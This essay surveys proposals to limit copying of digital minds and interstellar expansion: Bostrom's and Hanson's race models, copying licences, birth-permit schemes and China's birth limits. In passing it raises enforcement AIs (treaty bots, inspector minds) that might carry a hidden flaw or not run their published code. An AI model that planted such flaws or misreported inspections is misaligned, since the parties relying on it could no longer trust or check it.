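# Population Caps, Copying Licences and Expansion Treaties Without a World Government

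## Copying, expansion and the arrangements proposed to limit them

Population caps, copying licences and expansion treaties are proposed limits on how fast digital minds may multiply and how fast machine industry may spread through space. A digital mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI, is a program that anyone with spare hardware can copy in minutes. Writers on the subject expect two kinds of competition to follow. In a replication race, those who copy themselves fastest gain resources and influence at the expense of the rest. In an expansion race, competitors try to claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all the matter and energy of other star systems, which the literature calls the cosmic commons.

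The usual remedy is a cap, an agreed upper limit on the number of minds, the amount of computing hardware or the rate of growth. A cap is harder to enforce than to state, because a party that breaks it, openly or in secret, may gain a great deal while the others keep to it. Game theorists call such a breach defection. A world government could compel everyone to comply, and the arrangements described here are meant to achieve the same result without one.

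### Why copying drives incomes down

*The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), is the standard statement of the population argument. Average income is total income divided by the number of people, so it can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries. The political economist Thomas Malthus argued that higher wages lead to more surviving children, who then push wages back down. The growth of the last two centuries seems to refute him, but Bostrom thinks the refutation may be temporary.

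Bostrom describes two limits on human population growth. People want a moderate number of children, and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. Reproduction is also slow, since a couple can produce only about one child a year and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. By contrast, a copied mind can start work immediately with all the skills of the original, and Bostrom estimates that a population of such minds could double in days or less.

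Suppose the economy doubles every year, which is far faster than it grows today, while the number of digital minds doubles every month. After twelve months the economy is twice as large and the population is 4,096 times as large, so income per mind has fallen to 1/2,048 of its starting level. An average income of $100,000 would fall by almost half in the first month and to about $49 by the end of the year.

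Income stops falling at subsistence, which for a digital mind is the cost of the hardware and electricity that keep it running. At that level nobody can afford many more copies. A population whose income started at a thousand times its running costs would reach subsistence in a little under eleven months. A guaranteed minimum income would not help for long, because by the end of the year the tax base would have doubled while the number of claimants had grown 4,096-fold. Bostrom expects any such scheme to go bankrupt if copying remains unrestricted.

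Taste, the other limit on copying, can fail even if very few minds want to copy themselves. If one digital mind in a million enjoys copying itself and doubles its line every month while the rest abstain, its line will outnumber all the others after twenty months. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would copy themselves many times if they could.

A weakness of the worked example is that it fixes economic growth independently of copying, even though copies work and a workforce that doubled monthly would raise output too. To keep incomes level, though, output would also have to double monthly, and so, roughly, would the supply of chips, power and raw materials. Long-run growth depends on technological progress, as Bostrom (2009) notes in a later restatement, and invention seems unlikely to keep that pace for long. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason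 University, had already considered the same prospect in the 1990s. His essay, reissued as *If Uploads Come First* (2001), predicts that cheap copying of emulated people ("uploads") would lower wages while total wealth rose. Hanson advised accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than delaying or segregating them. The prediction of falling wages therefore does not settle whether copying should be capped, and much depends on who owns the hardware.

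New territory cannot grow as fast as a copying population either. If a civilization spread in every direction at the speed of light, its territory would grow with the cube of the time elapsed. After a thousand years, it would need another thousand to multiply its territory by eight, while a population that doubles monthly multiplies by eight in three months.

### The race for unclaimed space

Space can still be worth racing for if unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of colonist such a rule would favour in the very long run.

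The model treats space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed, meaning a small craft with enough equipment and information to start an economy, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. After a while the colony spends what it has built up on launching new seeds toward oases farther out. Many of them break down or hit dust on the way. Let R be the resources a colony can spend on seeds at launch, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Then the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found, as long as the targets are vacant, is

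G = R / (C × A)

A lineage's outward speed is the length of one hop divided by the time one generation takes, including both the wait at the oasis and the flight. Waiting longer produces more seeds but slows the advance.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. A patient colony grows for 100 years, doubling its resources every decade, and then sends 1,000 seeds to stars ten light-years away. The flight takes 20 years and one seed in a hundred survives, so the colony founds ten others and its line advances ten light-years every 120 years. An impatient colony with the same technology launches 33 years sooner. It can build only about 100 seeds, of which one survives, but its line advances the same ten light-years in 87 years. After 10,000 light-years, the impatient line is 33,000 years ahead and could have claimed every vacant star on the way, even though each patient colony founds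 ten times as many new ones.

Hanson's general argument is similar. If colonists at the leading edge could still increase their numbers, some could trade that increase for speed and move ahead of the rest. This process stops only when there is no surplus left to trade. At a stable frontier, G equals 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Slower strategies still exist behind the frontier.

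Colonists burn the commons when they use resources that could have supported people for a very long time to reach the next oasis sooner. If seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more at the frontier than a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, so a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each of the better seeds. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

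Several assumptions do the work here, and the result is only as good as they are:

- Nobody enforces property rights in vacant oases. If claims were secure before anyone arrived, arriving early would earn nothing.
- Colonists differ in their values and can act on them. A population that uniformly preferred to go slowly, and stayed that way, would go slowly.
- Nothing travels faster than light, so those far behind the frontier cannot catch or punish those on it.
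- Technology has stopped improving and is available to all. Otherwise a later, better-equipped expedition might overtake an early one.
- The race lasts for enough generations for selection to work.

Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter that retells the model without the mathematics, adds that a settled oasis takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer. When technology creates such a defensive advantage, it protects what people already hold, but it also makes landing first more valuable, because the first to land keeps the place indefinitely.

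According to the chapter, the home system can also send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who breaks the rules while it is still growing and inventing quickly. Once that growth slows, a fast enough group with a long enough lead can never be caught. Any agreement on expansion would therefore have to be in force before such a group gets away.

The selection argument looks sound to the extent that its assumptions hold. Hanson makes a modest claim for them, giving at least a 5 percent chance that they apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He also allows that a few colonists might stay behind at each oasis and fill the burnt-over region with life again. The 1998 paper leaves property rights and coordination among colonies to future work. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that wants rules against racing, concedes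 that the size of the waste is unclear.

### Why each party races although all would prefer restraint

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general pattern an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory with foragers. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the foragers they displaced, and on Assadi's reading no one decided that humanity should live this way.

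The table shows the mechanism. Two powers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing, where racing means copying without limit or launching probes as fast as possible. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a power that wasn't greedy and wanted only to avoid the worst result, 1, would race.

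The dilemma depends on how the four results rank, which could be different. If a race destroyed so much that both powers came away with nothing, the 2s would become 0s, and a power facing a determined racer would do better to yield. This game is called chicken, and the advantage goes to whichever power can commit to racing first. The amount a race would waste therefore affects both what kind of agreement could work and whether one is worth having.

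An agreement can also change the payoffs. Suppose both powers can detect a lone racer and impose a penalty worth 2 points. Racing against a restrained partner now yields 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from restraint, so each side prefers to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other to. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, because the parties keep it without a higher authority compelling them. It remains fragile, because if A comes to believe that B will race anyway and that the penalty will no longer apply, A again expects 2 from racing and 1 from restraint, and races as well.

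Such bargains exist among people. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found counterexamples to the ecologist Garrett Hardin's assumption that only the state could save a shared resource, by managing it or enforcing private ownership. Assadi retells one from Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, so they all got turns at the good spots. The fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

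The comparison with digital minds is encouraging only up to a point. A fisher who poaches a neighbour's spot for a week gains a week's catch, but a power that secretly copies minds for a year, doubling their number every month, ends up with 4,096 times as many and may no longer need to care about penalties. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), identifies the same danger in space, where a society with access to unclaimed resources could quickly grow far larger than societies without it and leave them powerless in a conflict.

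### The singleton and the four alternatives

The most direct way out of the dilemma is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton. According to Bostrom, such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

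The concept of a singleton is wider than that of world government. A world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine, or even a universal moral code that was self-enforcing because its followers favoured one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies existed within reach. Bostrom holds that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. He identifies the main danger as the whole civilization going bad if its singleton does.

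That danger is one reason to look for weaker arrangements, and four kinds recur in the literature. They can be combined. A treaty that bound everyone permanently might meet Bostrom's definition.

A copying licence is official permission to copy a digital mind or create a new one. Bostrom and Shulman argue for regulating the creation of digital minds, partly because a universal safety net could not otherwise survive. They accept that this would require society to be able to monitor any hardware that could house such a mind, including privately owned computers.

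Negotiated growth limits apply between powers rather than within one. As a precedent, Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because it succeeded without a world state. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to limit the pace of development itself by slowing AI research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. For enforcement, Bostrom and Shulman suggest treaty bots, which are AIs built to carry out and enforce a treaty and which all parties can inspect.

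A club is a group of powers that accept limits among themselves and treat outsiders worse than members. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar. It helps countries with civilian nuclear power and, according to Assadi, withholds that help from those it finds to be building weapons in violation of the non-proliferation treaty. A club's members worry particularly about entrants, which are parties not bound by the agreement that become large enough to matter.

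Colonization agreements set rules for what leaves the solar system. Forethought proposes that every probe carry a nightwatchman, an AI that would remain the dominant power in the new colony, enforce a short list of universal rules and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The rules could include limits on wasteful racing.

| Arrangement | What it limits | Who enforces it | Who could break it |
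|---|---|---|---|
| Copying licences | The creation of new or further digital minds | A public authority that inspects computing hardware | Owners of hidden hardware; a government that hands out licences freely to outgrow its rivals |
| Negotiated growth limits | The number of minds, the amount of hardware or the pace of development | The parties themselves, perhaps through treaty bots | A party with a secret programme, or one that plants a hidden flaw in the treaty bot |
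| Clubs of major powers | Growth and expansion by members; outsiders' access to what members control | The members, by withholding benefits and applying joint pressure | A member that leaves once it is strong enough; an entrant that can do without the club |
| Colonization agreements | The launch of probes, the seizure of others' claims and the resources spent on speed | A nightwatchman in every colony | Anyone who launches before the rules take effect; a colony that finds a flaw in its nightwatchman |

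## The view that only a singleton can hold a cap

Advocates of these four arrangements hope to make them work in a world of several independent powers. In the 2004 paper that sets out the population argument, Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that such a world could keep a cap for long. He concludes that only a singleton could control how its inhabitants evolve.

Bostrom worries about more than poverty. In one of his scenarios, uploads find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and finally decision-making from specialised modules than to do this work themselves, until the economy is full of sophisticated machinery but has no conscious minds. In another, minds stay conscious, but those that work without pause crowd out those that make time for art, play or friendship. Bostrom calls minds that keep both consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing.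 Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, or maximizers for short.

Maximizers could do great harm without killing anyone. The number of eudaemonic minds might not fall, but the maximizers could take nearly all the remaining space, sunlight and matter. Bostrom would still count that as a disaster, because eudaemonic minds could have put those resources to better use. He asks what people could do if competition led to either scenario, without claiming that it will.

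### Why screening out the maximizers fails

One remedy is to keep maximizers from arising. Random copying errors would be easy to prevent, since a digital mind's owner could check each copy against the original before running it. Designers could also encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would wreck the machine.

But new kinds of mind can arise without copying errors. Uploads that exchange modules, and minds that add new abilities, may behave in ways nobody predicted. A mind can also become a maximizer as it matures, or pick up that ambition from others. To rule this out, a society might have to ban experiment, enhancement and social reorganization. Bostrom thinks such a fossilized world would be undesirable in itself.

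A more basic difficulty is that some maximizers probably exist already. Bostrom expects that some people today who would copy themselves would gladly give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Prevention would work only if there were no such people, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example in laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. This step is hard to fault, since a screening programme would have to catch every existing maximizer and foresee who else might become one.

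### Changing what pays

The alternative is to let maximizers exist but change the rewards so that they do not take over. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine who has the most descendants. Bostrom rejects the complaint that such a policy would prop up the unfit, because what counts as fit depends partly on how a society is set up.

Bostrom does not want to drive maximizers out of every niche, since many would be harmless or useful. Robots that owned property but had no feelings might even increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic minds ended up with more. A ban on outsourcing mental work would be crude and wasteful, because many tasks are done best that way. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest return.

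Bostrom argues that eudaemonic minds would need a subsidy even if people valued them and could pay for them themselves, because the market would fail to protect them. This is partly because property rights are imperfect. Powerful maximizers could rob the others or get governments to pass laws in their favour, and no one yet has property rights in the cosmic commons. Values can also drift, and if even a few eudaemonic minds or their offspring turn into maximizers, an equal number of maximizers must become eudaemonic to keep the balance. People may also free ride. A million people may all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the far future, but each sees that a single contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

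A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what a tax could do. Suppose eudaemonic minds and maximizers each own half of a country's wealth, and the eudaemonic minds' wealth grows by 8 percent a year while the maximizers' grows by 12 percent. After a century, the eudaemonic minds own less than 3 percent of the total. If the government instead takes 2 percent of the maximizers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic minds, both groups' wealth grows by 10 percent a year and the split stays even.

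### Selection between powers

Suppose a neighbouring country starts with the same wealth and the same even split but has no such tax. At first its economy also grows by 10 percent a year, but growth speeds up as the maximizers take over. After a century the neighbour is about three times as rich as the country with the tax, and after two centuries about eighteen times as rich. The tax has ended selection among minds inside one country but not selection among countries.

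Bostrom's central argument is that a local power can control evolution at home, but unless its policy also happens to maximize its output, it loses ground to rivals that care only about growth. Eventually it must drop the policy or become marginal. With digital minds this could happen quickly. If two powers started at the same size, and the restrained one doubled every year while its rival doubled every six months, the rival would be 1,024 times as large after ten years.

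Restraint may collapse even sooner, because a government that expects its rivals to overrun it may scale back its eudaemonic policies while it is still strong enough to compete. Similarly, if everyone expects a cap to fail in fifty years, it will be hard to keep in the forty-ninth year, and therefore also in the forty-eighth.

The strength of the argument depends on how much a power loses by restraining itself, which varies with what the cap limits. A contributor to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a later book by Bostrom, points out that the owner of a given amount of hardware can choose between running many copies and running fewer minds faster. A cap on the number of minds might therefore reduce a power's output only slightly, at least in work that does not need many workers at once. A power could not make up for a cap on hardware in this way.

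Bostrom's argument also requires that losing ground be dangerous, which it might not be if defenders have a strong advantage. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers in the Indian Ocean who kept their way of life. Farming peoples may have been unable to reach them before ocean navigation improved. A well-defended power might likewise keep a cap on copying at home for as long as it wished, but its defences would not protect the cosmic commons from expansion by others. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for limits on expansion than for caps on copying.

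### The detour through war

Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic minds might survive without anyone planning for it. If property rights broke down and a general war for resources followed, advanced minds could negotiate alliances, which plants and animals cannot do. The fighting would therefore probably not divide neatly into eudaemonic minds on one side and maximizers on the other. Eudaemonic minds would not necessarily die out for being less efficient, even though the less efficient species usually does when two compete for one niche.

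Advanced minds might also be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it, by letting others scan their minds or by altering their own motives. Coalitions would then bid for members when war broke out, and some eudaemonic minds would get good terms from the coalition that went on to win. Since nobody could switch sides afterwards, the winners would have to honour those terms for ever.

Bostrom calls this route a detour because it leads, through war, to a kind of singleton that people could have created directly. The victorious alliance would be one because it would enforce basic laws on its members, face no outside competitor and have to keep internal developments from overturning its constitution. He would rather skip the war, which would waste resources and kill people. The detour also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, and Bostrom admits that this is a large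 assumption.

### Whether the thesis is true by definition

If an alliance of separate members can be a singleton, it is hard to say what could not be one. The 2004 list of possible forms includes "a stable alliance of leading powers" as well as a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom goes further in the later note defining the term. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those values and everyone who held them as a single agency. He finds only one essential property in all singletons, the ability to solve global coordination problems. The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is just as broad, requiring only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

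Keeping a worldwide cap is a global coordination problem. If anything that can solve such problems counts as a singleton, then the thesis says only that something able to hold a cap is needed to hold one. Any treaty or club that succeeded would count as a singleton, so no evidence could count against the thesis.

In an exchange in *Superintelligence 18*, one participant proposed treating a person and all their copies as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income, so that anyone who made more copies would dilute only their own share. Another objected that efficient units would use force, hacking, persuasion or politics to take resources from less efficient ones. The first participant then assumed a monopoly of power to keep order among the units. The critic replied that any system is feasible on that assumption, and that asking where the monopoly comes from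 leads back to a singleton.

On a stricter reading the thesis does have content, because Bostrom's formal definition also requires supremacy over all rivals and control of taxation and territory. But the 2004 argument shows only that restraint has to be universal and lasting, not that a cap needs all this. Powers that kept to a common schedule of taxes and limits could meet both requirements while each collected its own taxes and governed its own land. In the paper's abstract, Bostrom calls only for "a globally coordinated policy" and does not mention a singleton.

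Assadi has the same difficulty separating world government from coordination among many states. Assadi uses the test of the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate violence, meaning that others may use force only as far as the state permits. Assadi cannot tell whether the United States was one state or many by this test under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and so cannot classify a future worldwide confederation of the same kind. The Congress of those years could declare war and make treaties but could not levy taxes. Even if it had governed the whole Earth, it would not have been a singleton by Bostrom's strict definition, though it might have been by his broad one.

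The thesis becomes testable if it describes what an arrangement must do and leaves open what to call it. On that version, an arrangement can hold a cap in the long run only if it meets three conditions:

- It covers every party strong enough to matter. This would be false if restrained powers could hold their own for many generations beside unrestrained ones.
- It stops entrants from growing large outside it. This would be false if latecomers stayed too weak to upset the cap even when nobody hindered them.
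- It prevents its own drift, so that neither its rules nor the members who apply them change under competition from within. This would be false if competition tended to correct such changes.

A world government would have to meet the third condition too, which is easy to overlook. Assadi notes that a government that lasted a million years and then broke up into rival states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

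Bostrom suggests that a singleton might avoid drift across space by giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws. One of those laws would require colonizers to pass the desire on to all their descendants. Checks on each new generation would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

It is not quite enough for the chance of defection to approach zero over the generations, because the risks add up. If that chance were 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance that a line stayed loyal for n generations would be 1/(n + 1), which also approaches zero. If the risk instead began at 1 percent and halved with every generation, the total could never exceed 2 percent. Each new colony could also defect, so the risk per colony would have to fall faster than the number of colonies grew.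 Bostrom's further suggestion, that a singleton postpone wide colonization until it has the necessary control technology, therefore seems essential to the scheme.

### Unification by treaty

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a peaceful route to the same end under the heading "Unification by treaty". It assumes a world that already contains several superintelligent systems and lists what they could gain by agreement. They could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best pace for everyone, and develop more advanced machine minds without a rush. Uniform rules could protect digital minds from abuse and guarantee everyone a standard of living, "which would require some form of population control". As with other international agreements, the difficulty would be making the parties comply.

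These terms include a population cap and an expansion treaty, and the book discusses them among the ways a world of many powers could still become a singleton. The disagreement with those who prefer treaties is about what happens after the signing. The cap lasts only while all the members want to stay, unless they permanently give up the means to leave, in which case they have created something very close to a singleton even in the strict sense.

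*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative forum essay, predicts that parties with advanced AI would choose to give up their military power permanently once an acceptable agreement existed, because each would prefer this to a balance of power that could still be challenged. Small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones and eventually produce a singleton with a monopoly on force, though not necessarily on anything else. A reader argues in a comment on the essay that the possibility of such deals makes evolutionary pressure far weaker than deliberate design, and therefore gives less weight to futures like Hanson's race through the cosmic commons. That would undercut Bostrom's premise that selection is the default, provided the deals were made before a fast-growing power no longer needed them.

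A commenter on *Pause at least after unipolarity* is less sure that the world must end up under one power, and is drawn to the writer Richard Ngo's suggestion that this outcome may seem natural partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that the century would end in global war, world government or a collapse of population, and none of these happened. Rival nuclear powers have coexisted since then, which is some evidence that a divided world can last. It is weaker evidence about copying, because nuclear arsenals do not multiply by themselves and a state that falls behind can still deter attack.

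A singleton would also lack the outside competition that can correct a failing state. Bostrom observes that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, better ideas can arrive from abroad and more successful neighbours can overtake it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. The 2004 paper leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now, because one could reduce some risks but make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely.

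## The view that copying should be licensed

A singleton could impose a population cap on everyone, but a single state could start by requiring a copying licence for each new digital mind within its borders. Bostrom and Shulman give three reasons for doing so, which concern elections, public benefits and the lives of the copies themselves. All three depend on how fast and cheaply minds could multiply.

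### Voters, benefits and bad lives

Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, whoever can make the most voters wins elections. A party that started with 1,000 loyal minds and doubled their number every month would have 131 million after 17 months, enough to outvote an electorate of 100 million. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify one person, one vote. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they argue that a majority of digital minds would also control benefit payments and property law.

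The next reason to license copying is the cost of a universal safety net. Suppose a state can afford 10 million basic incomes. It starts with 1 million digital minds. Their number doubles every month, while the state's revenue doubles every year. After t months there are 2^t million digital minds and enough money for 10 × 2^(t/12) million incomes. The money runs out when 2^(11t/12) = 10, which gives t ≈ 3.6. So in less than four months, there would be about 12 million digital minds, and their incomes would use up the whole budget even if no human claimed anything.

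An equal payment to everyone would then have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom note that spending the money where it does the most good would not help humans either, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. That seems right, but the money in the example would still run out in under eleven months if each digital mind received only 1 percent of a human's income.

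Bostrom and Shulman's remaining reason is that the creators of digital minds may not care about them. Most human parents feel affection for their children, but the people at a firm that makes minds for profit may feel none. Regulators should therefore prevent the creation of minds that would have bad lives, whether because of mistreatment or how their makers designed them. Bostrom and Shulman do not think a mind's consent is enough, because a creator could engineer that consent and one unusually compliant worker could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also expect economic pressure to delete minds as soon as a more productive version can use the same hardware, so minds capable of living for a very long time might exist only briefly.

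These reasons call for different rules. A state could protect elections by changing how votes are counted, without limiting copying. It could protect the budget by requiring every copy to arrive with enough money to live on. To prevent bad lives, it would have to check how each mind is designed and treated, even if there were only one mind. None of these rules caps the total number of minds, and wages could still fall to subsistence with all of them in place.

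### What each instrument limits

Shulman and Bostrom mention reproductive permits allocated by quota, and a bond that prospective parents would post to cover their offspring's needs. Hanson objects to limits on reproduction and would accept at most a tax. The table compares these with the other main options.

| Instrument | What it limits | How a creator could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | All copying | Copy in secret or on hardware abroad |
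| Quota | The number of new minds per creator or per year | Register copies under other people's names |
| Tax on each copy | Copies that would earn less than the tax | Hide copies, or move to a state with a lower tax |
| Tradable permits | The total number of minds, while a market decides who makes them | Forge permits, or run several minds on one permit |
| Duty to endow each copy with capital | Copies whose creators cannot afford to support them | Lend the copy its capital and take it back after the inspection |
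| Reduced political rights for illegal copies | The political gain from copying | Disguise copies as unrelated minds, or use them to campaign instead of to vote |

Any rule that counts copies must define what counts as a copy. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact duplicate is a new person or another instance of the original. Counting also gets harder if a creator runs each copy for an hour a day, merges two minds into a larger one, or stores a thousand copies and starts them just before an election. Regulators could count computing power instead, but that would limit hardware rather than the number of minds.

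A ban is the easiest rule to state but may be the most tempting to break, because a few illegal copies would face little competition and could earn a lot. The state can instead set the number of copies with a quota or the price of the right to make one with a tax, but it cannot know in advance what the other will be. If a copy earns its owner $50,000 a year after running costs, the owner earns back a one-off tax of $10,000 in less than three months, so the tax discourages hardly anyone. If copies stay useful for ten years, the tax starts to stop people only when those earnings have fallen to about $1,000 a year, and by then wages have lost most of their value.

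Requiring anyone who copies a mind to endow the copy would tie population growth to wealth. If a mind costs $100 a year to run and safe investments return 5 percent after inflation, then $2,000 keeps it running indefinitely. No copy would need public support unless returns fell or electricity became more expensive. However, a billionaire could endow half a million copies, so this rule would do little to protect elections.

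Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication. This removes the reward for manufacturing voters even when nobody prevents the copying, but it does not affect copies made for work. For duplicates in general, Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule much like the "citizen unit", under which creators would share their vote with the copies they make.

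### Boulding's birth permits

Economists have discussed tradable permits for human births since Kenneth Boulding proposed them in 1964. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes the passage in full. Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population level. The unit would be the "deci-child", and a woman with ten could legally have one child. Women who wanted fewer children could sell their units to those who wanted more. Boulding thought this would combine the least social control with the most individual freedom. He also expected it to make incomes more equal, because the rich would have many children and become poorer while the poor would have few and become richer.

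In 1975 Heer suggested amending the scheme so that the government would buy up permits to match the number of unlicensed births, which would keep the total on target. He also suggested giving a woman whose child died before eighteen enough units to have another. De la Croix and Gosseries, who knew of no country that had tried such permits, examined who would gain from trading them. In their model, less skilled parents have more children than skilled ones. They find that cheap permits shift money to the rich, presumably because poor families still want more children than their permits allow and have to buy more. Expensive permits benefit the poor, who then have an incentive to sell.

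Boulding imagined that people who loved children would buy many of the permits, but the highest bidders for permits to copy digital minds would be those who could make the most money from one more worker. A permit market could therefore hold the population's size steady while its makeup shifted toward Bostrom's maximizers. Rich buyers would not necessarily become poorer, since their copies might soon earn back the price.

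Replacing the dead is also harder to arrange. If deleting a mind let its owner reuse the permit, owners would have a reason to delete each mind as soon as a more profitable one appeared, which is the rapid turnover that worries Shulman and Bostrom. A state could avoid this by cancelling the permit and issuing a new one to somebody else. Heer's remedy for unlicensed births would probably fail. A thousand unlicensed copies that doubled every month would number about 4 million after a year, and the government would have to buy that many permits to stay on target.

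### Inspecting private computers

All these instruments require the state to know which minds exist and where they came from. Bostrom and Shulman see a reason to monitor private computers beyond counting copies. Someone could create, imprison or kill a digital mind inside a computer without anybody else noticing, so they think something like a child protection service may be necessary. Pirating software could also amount to kidnapping if the software is a person.

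To reconcile monitoring with privacy, they suggest that digital minds do the inspecting. An inspector mind would get full access to a private machine, look for crimes such as unlicensed copying and report whether it had found any. It would then delete its memories of the inspection, which a human inspector could not do, so that no other information about the owner left the machine. If its source code were public, both the owner and the state could check how it worked.

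This protects the owner's secrets only if the inspector really runs the published code, which is also a problem with treaty bots. It does not limit what a government may tell the inspector to look for. Bostrom and Shulman themselves list gambling, drug and minimum-wage laws among the rules that might apply inside computers once most people live and work there. A government that wanted to find dissidents could use the same access.

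Owners could hide whole machines, or show the inspector a fake version of what a machine was doing. Bostrom and Shulman also acknowledge that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to conceal. A state that cannot read what is on a machine can still limit unlicensed copying by tracking hardware, since a computer with room for 10,000 minds cannot run a million at full speed.

### China's birth limits

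China's birth limits are the closest human precedent. From 1973 the government promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, with a maximum of two in cities and three in the countryside. In 1979 it introduced the one-child policy, though it soon allowed many exceptions. For example, rural couples in a growing number of provinces could have a second child if their first was a girl.

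China's one-child policy worked much like a licensing system. *Illegal births and legal abortions* (Hemminki, Wu and colleagues, 2005) reports that a woman needed official permission to be pregnant. The couple had to qualify under the rules on family size, and in some places the village or workplace also had to have room in its yearly quota. Many villages asked married women to take a pregnancy test every two or three months. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) lists typical local penalties for a birth above the quota. Parents could lose 10 to 20 percent of their wages for three to fourteen years, government employees could lose their chance of promotion, and the child might have no place in a public school.

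Fertility fell steeply, but much of the fall came before the one-child policy. The total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at that year's birth rates, fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.75 in 1979 (Yang, Jiang and Sánchez-Barricarte, *China's fertility change*, 2022). To estimate how much of the decline was due to the limits, Gietel-Basten and colleagues constructed a "synthetic China", an average of other countries weighted to resemble China before each policy began. They found that the 1973 limits reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the decade, while the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect.

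Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, objects to the choice of comparison countries. Missing data had excluded 123 countries, which on average had higher fertility than the 64 that remained. South Korea, where the economy was growing extremely fast and the birth rate was collapsing, made up three-quarters of the comparison for the one-child period. Goodkind calculates that extending the comparison used for the 1973 limits to the present would imply that birth limits as a whole had reduced China's population by at least 700 million. He also argues that births would have rebounded in the 1980s without the stricter policy, because many couples had been prevented from having children they wanted. In areas where fines were twice as high as elsewhere, parents tended to have 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children.

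The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, especially after 1979. Goodkind's point about South Korea is serious, but his estimate depends on a rebound that nobody could observe. Both sides credit the limits of the 1970s with a large reduction in births, but those limits relied on more than gentle persuasion. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) documents that officials were already recording women's menstrual cycles and pressing those who became pregnant without permission to have abortions.

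Evasion was common. Yang and colleagues report that 13 million people had no household registration at the time of the 2010 census, most of them born outside the quota. By one estimate they cite, the 2000 census had missed 19 percent of children under five. Hemminki and colleagues write that families hid children and registered them later, sometimes as immigrants. Some officials also filed false reports, because from the early 1990s they could lose bonuses or their jobs if their district missed its targets.

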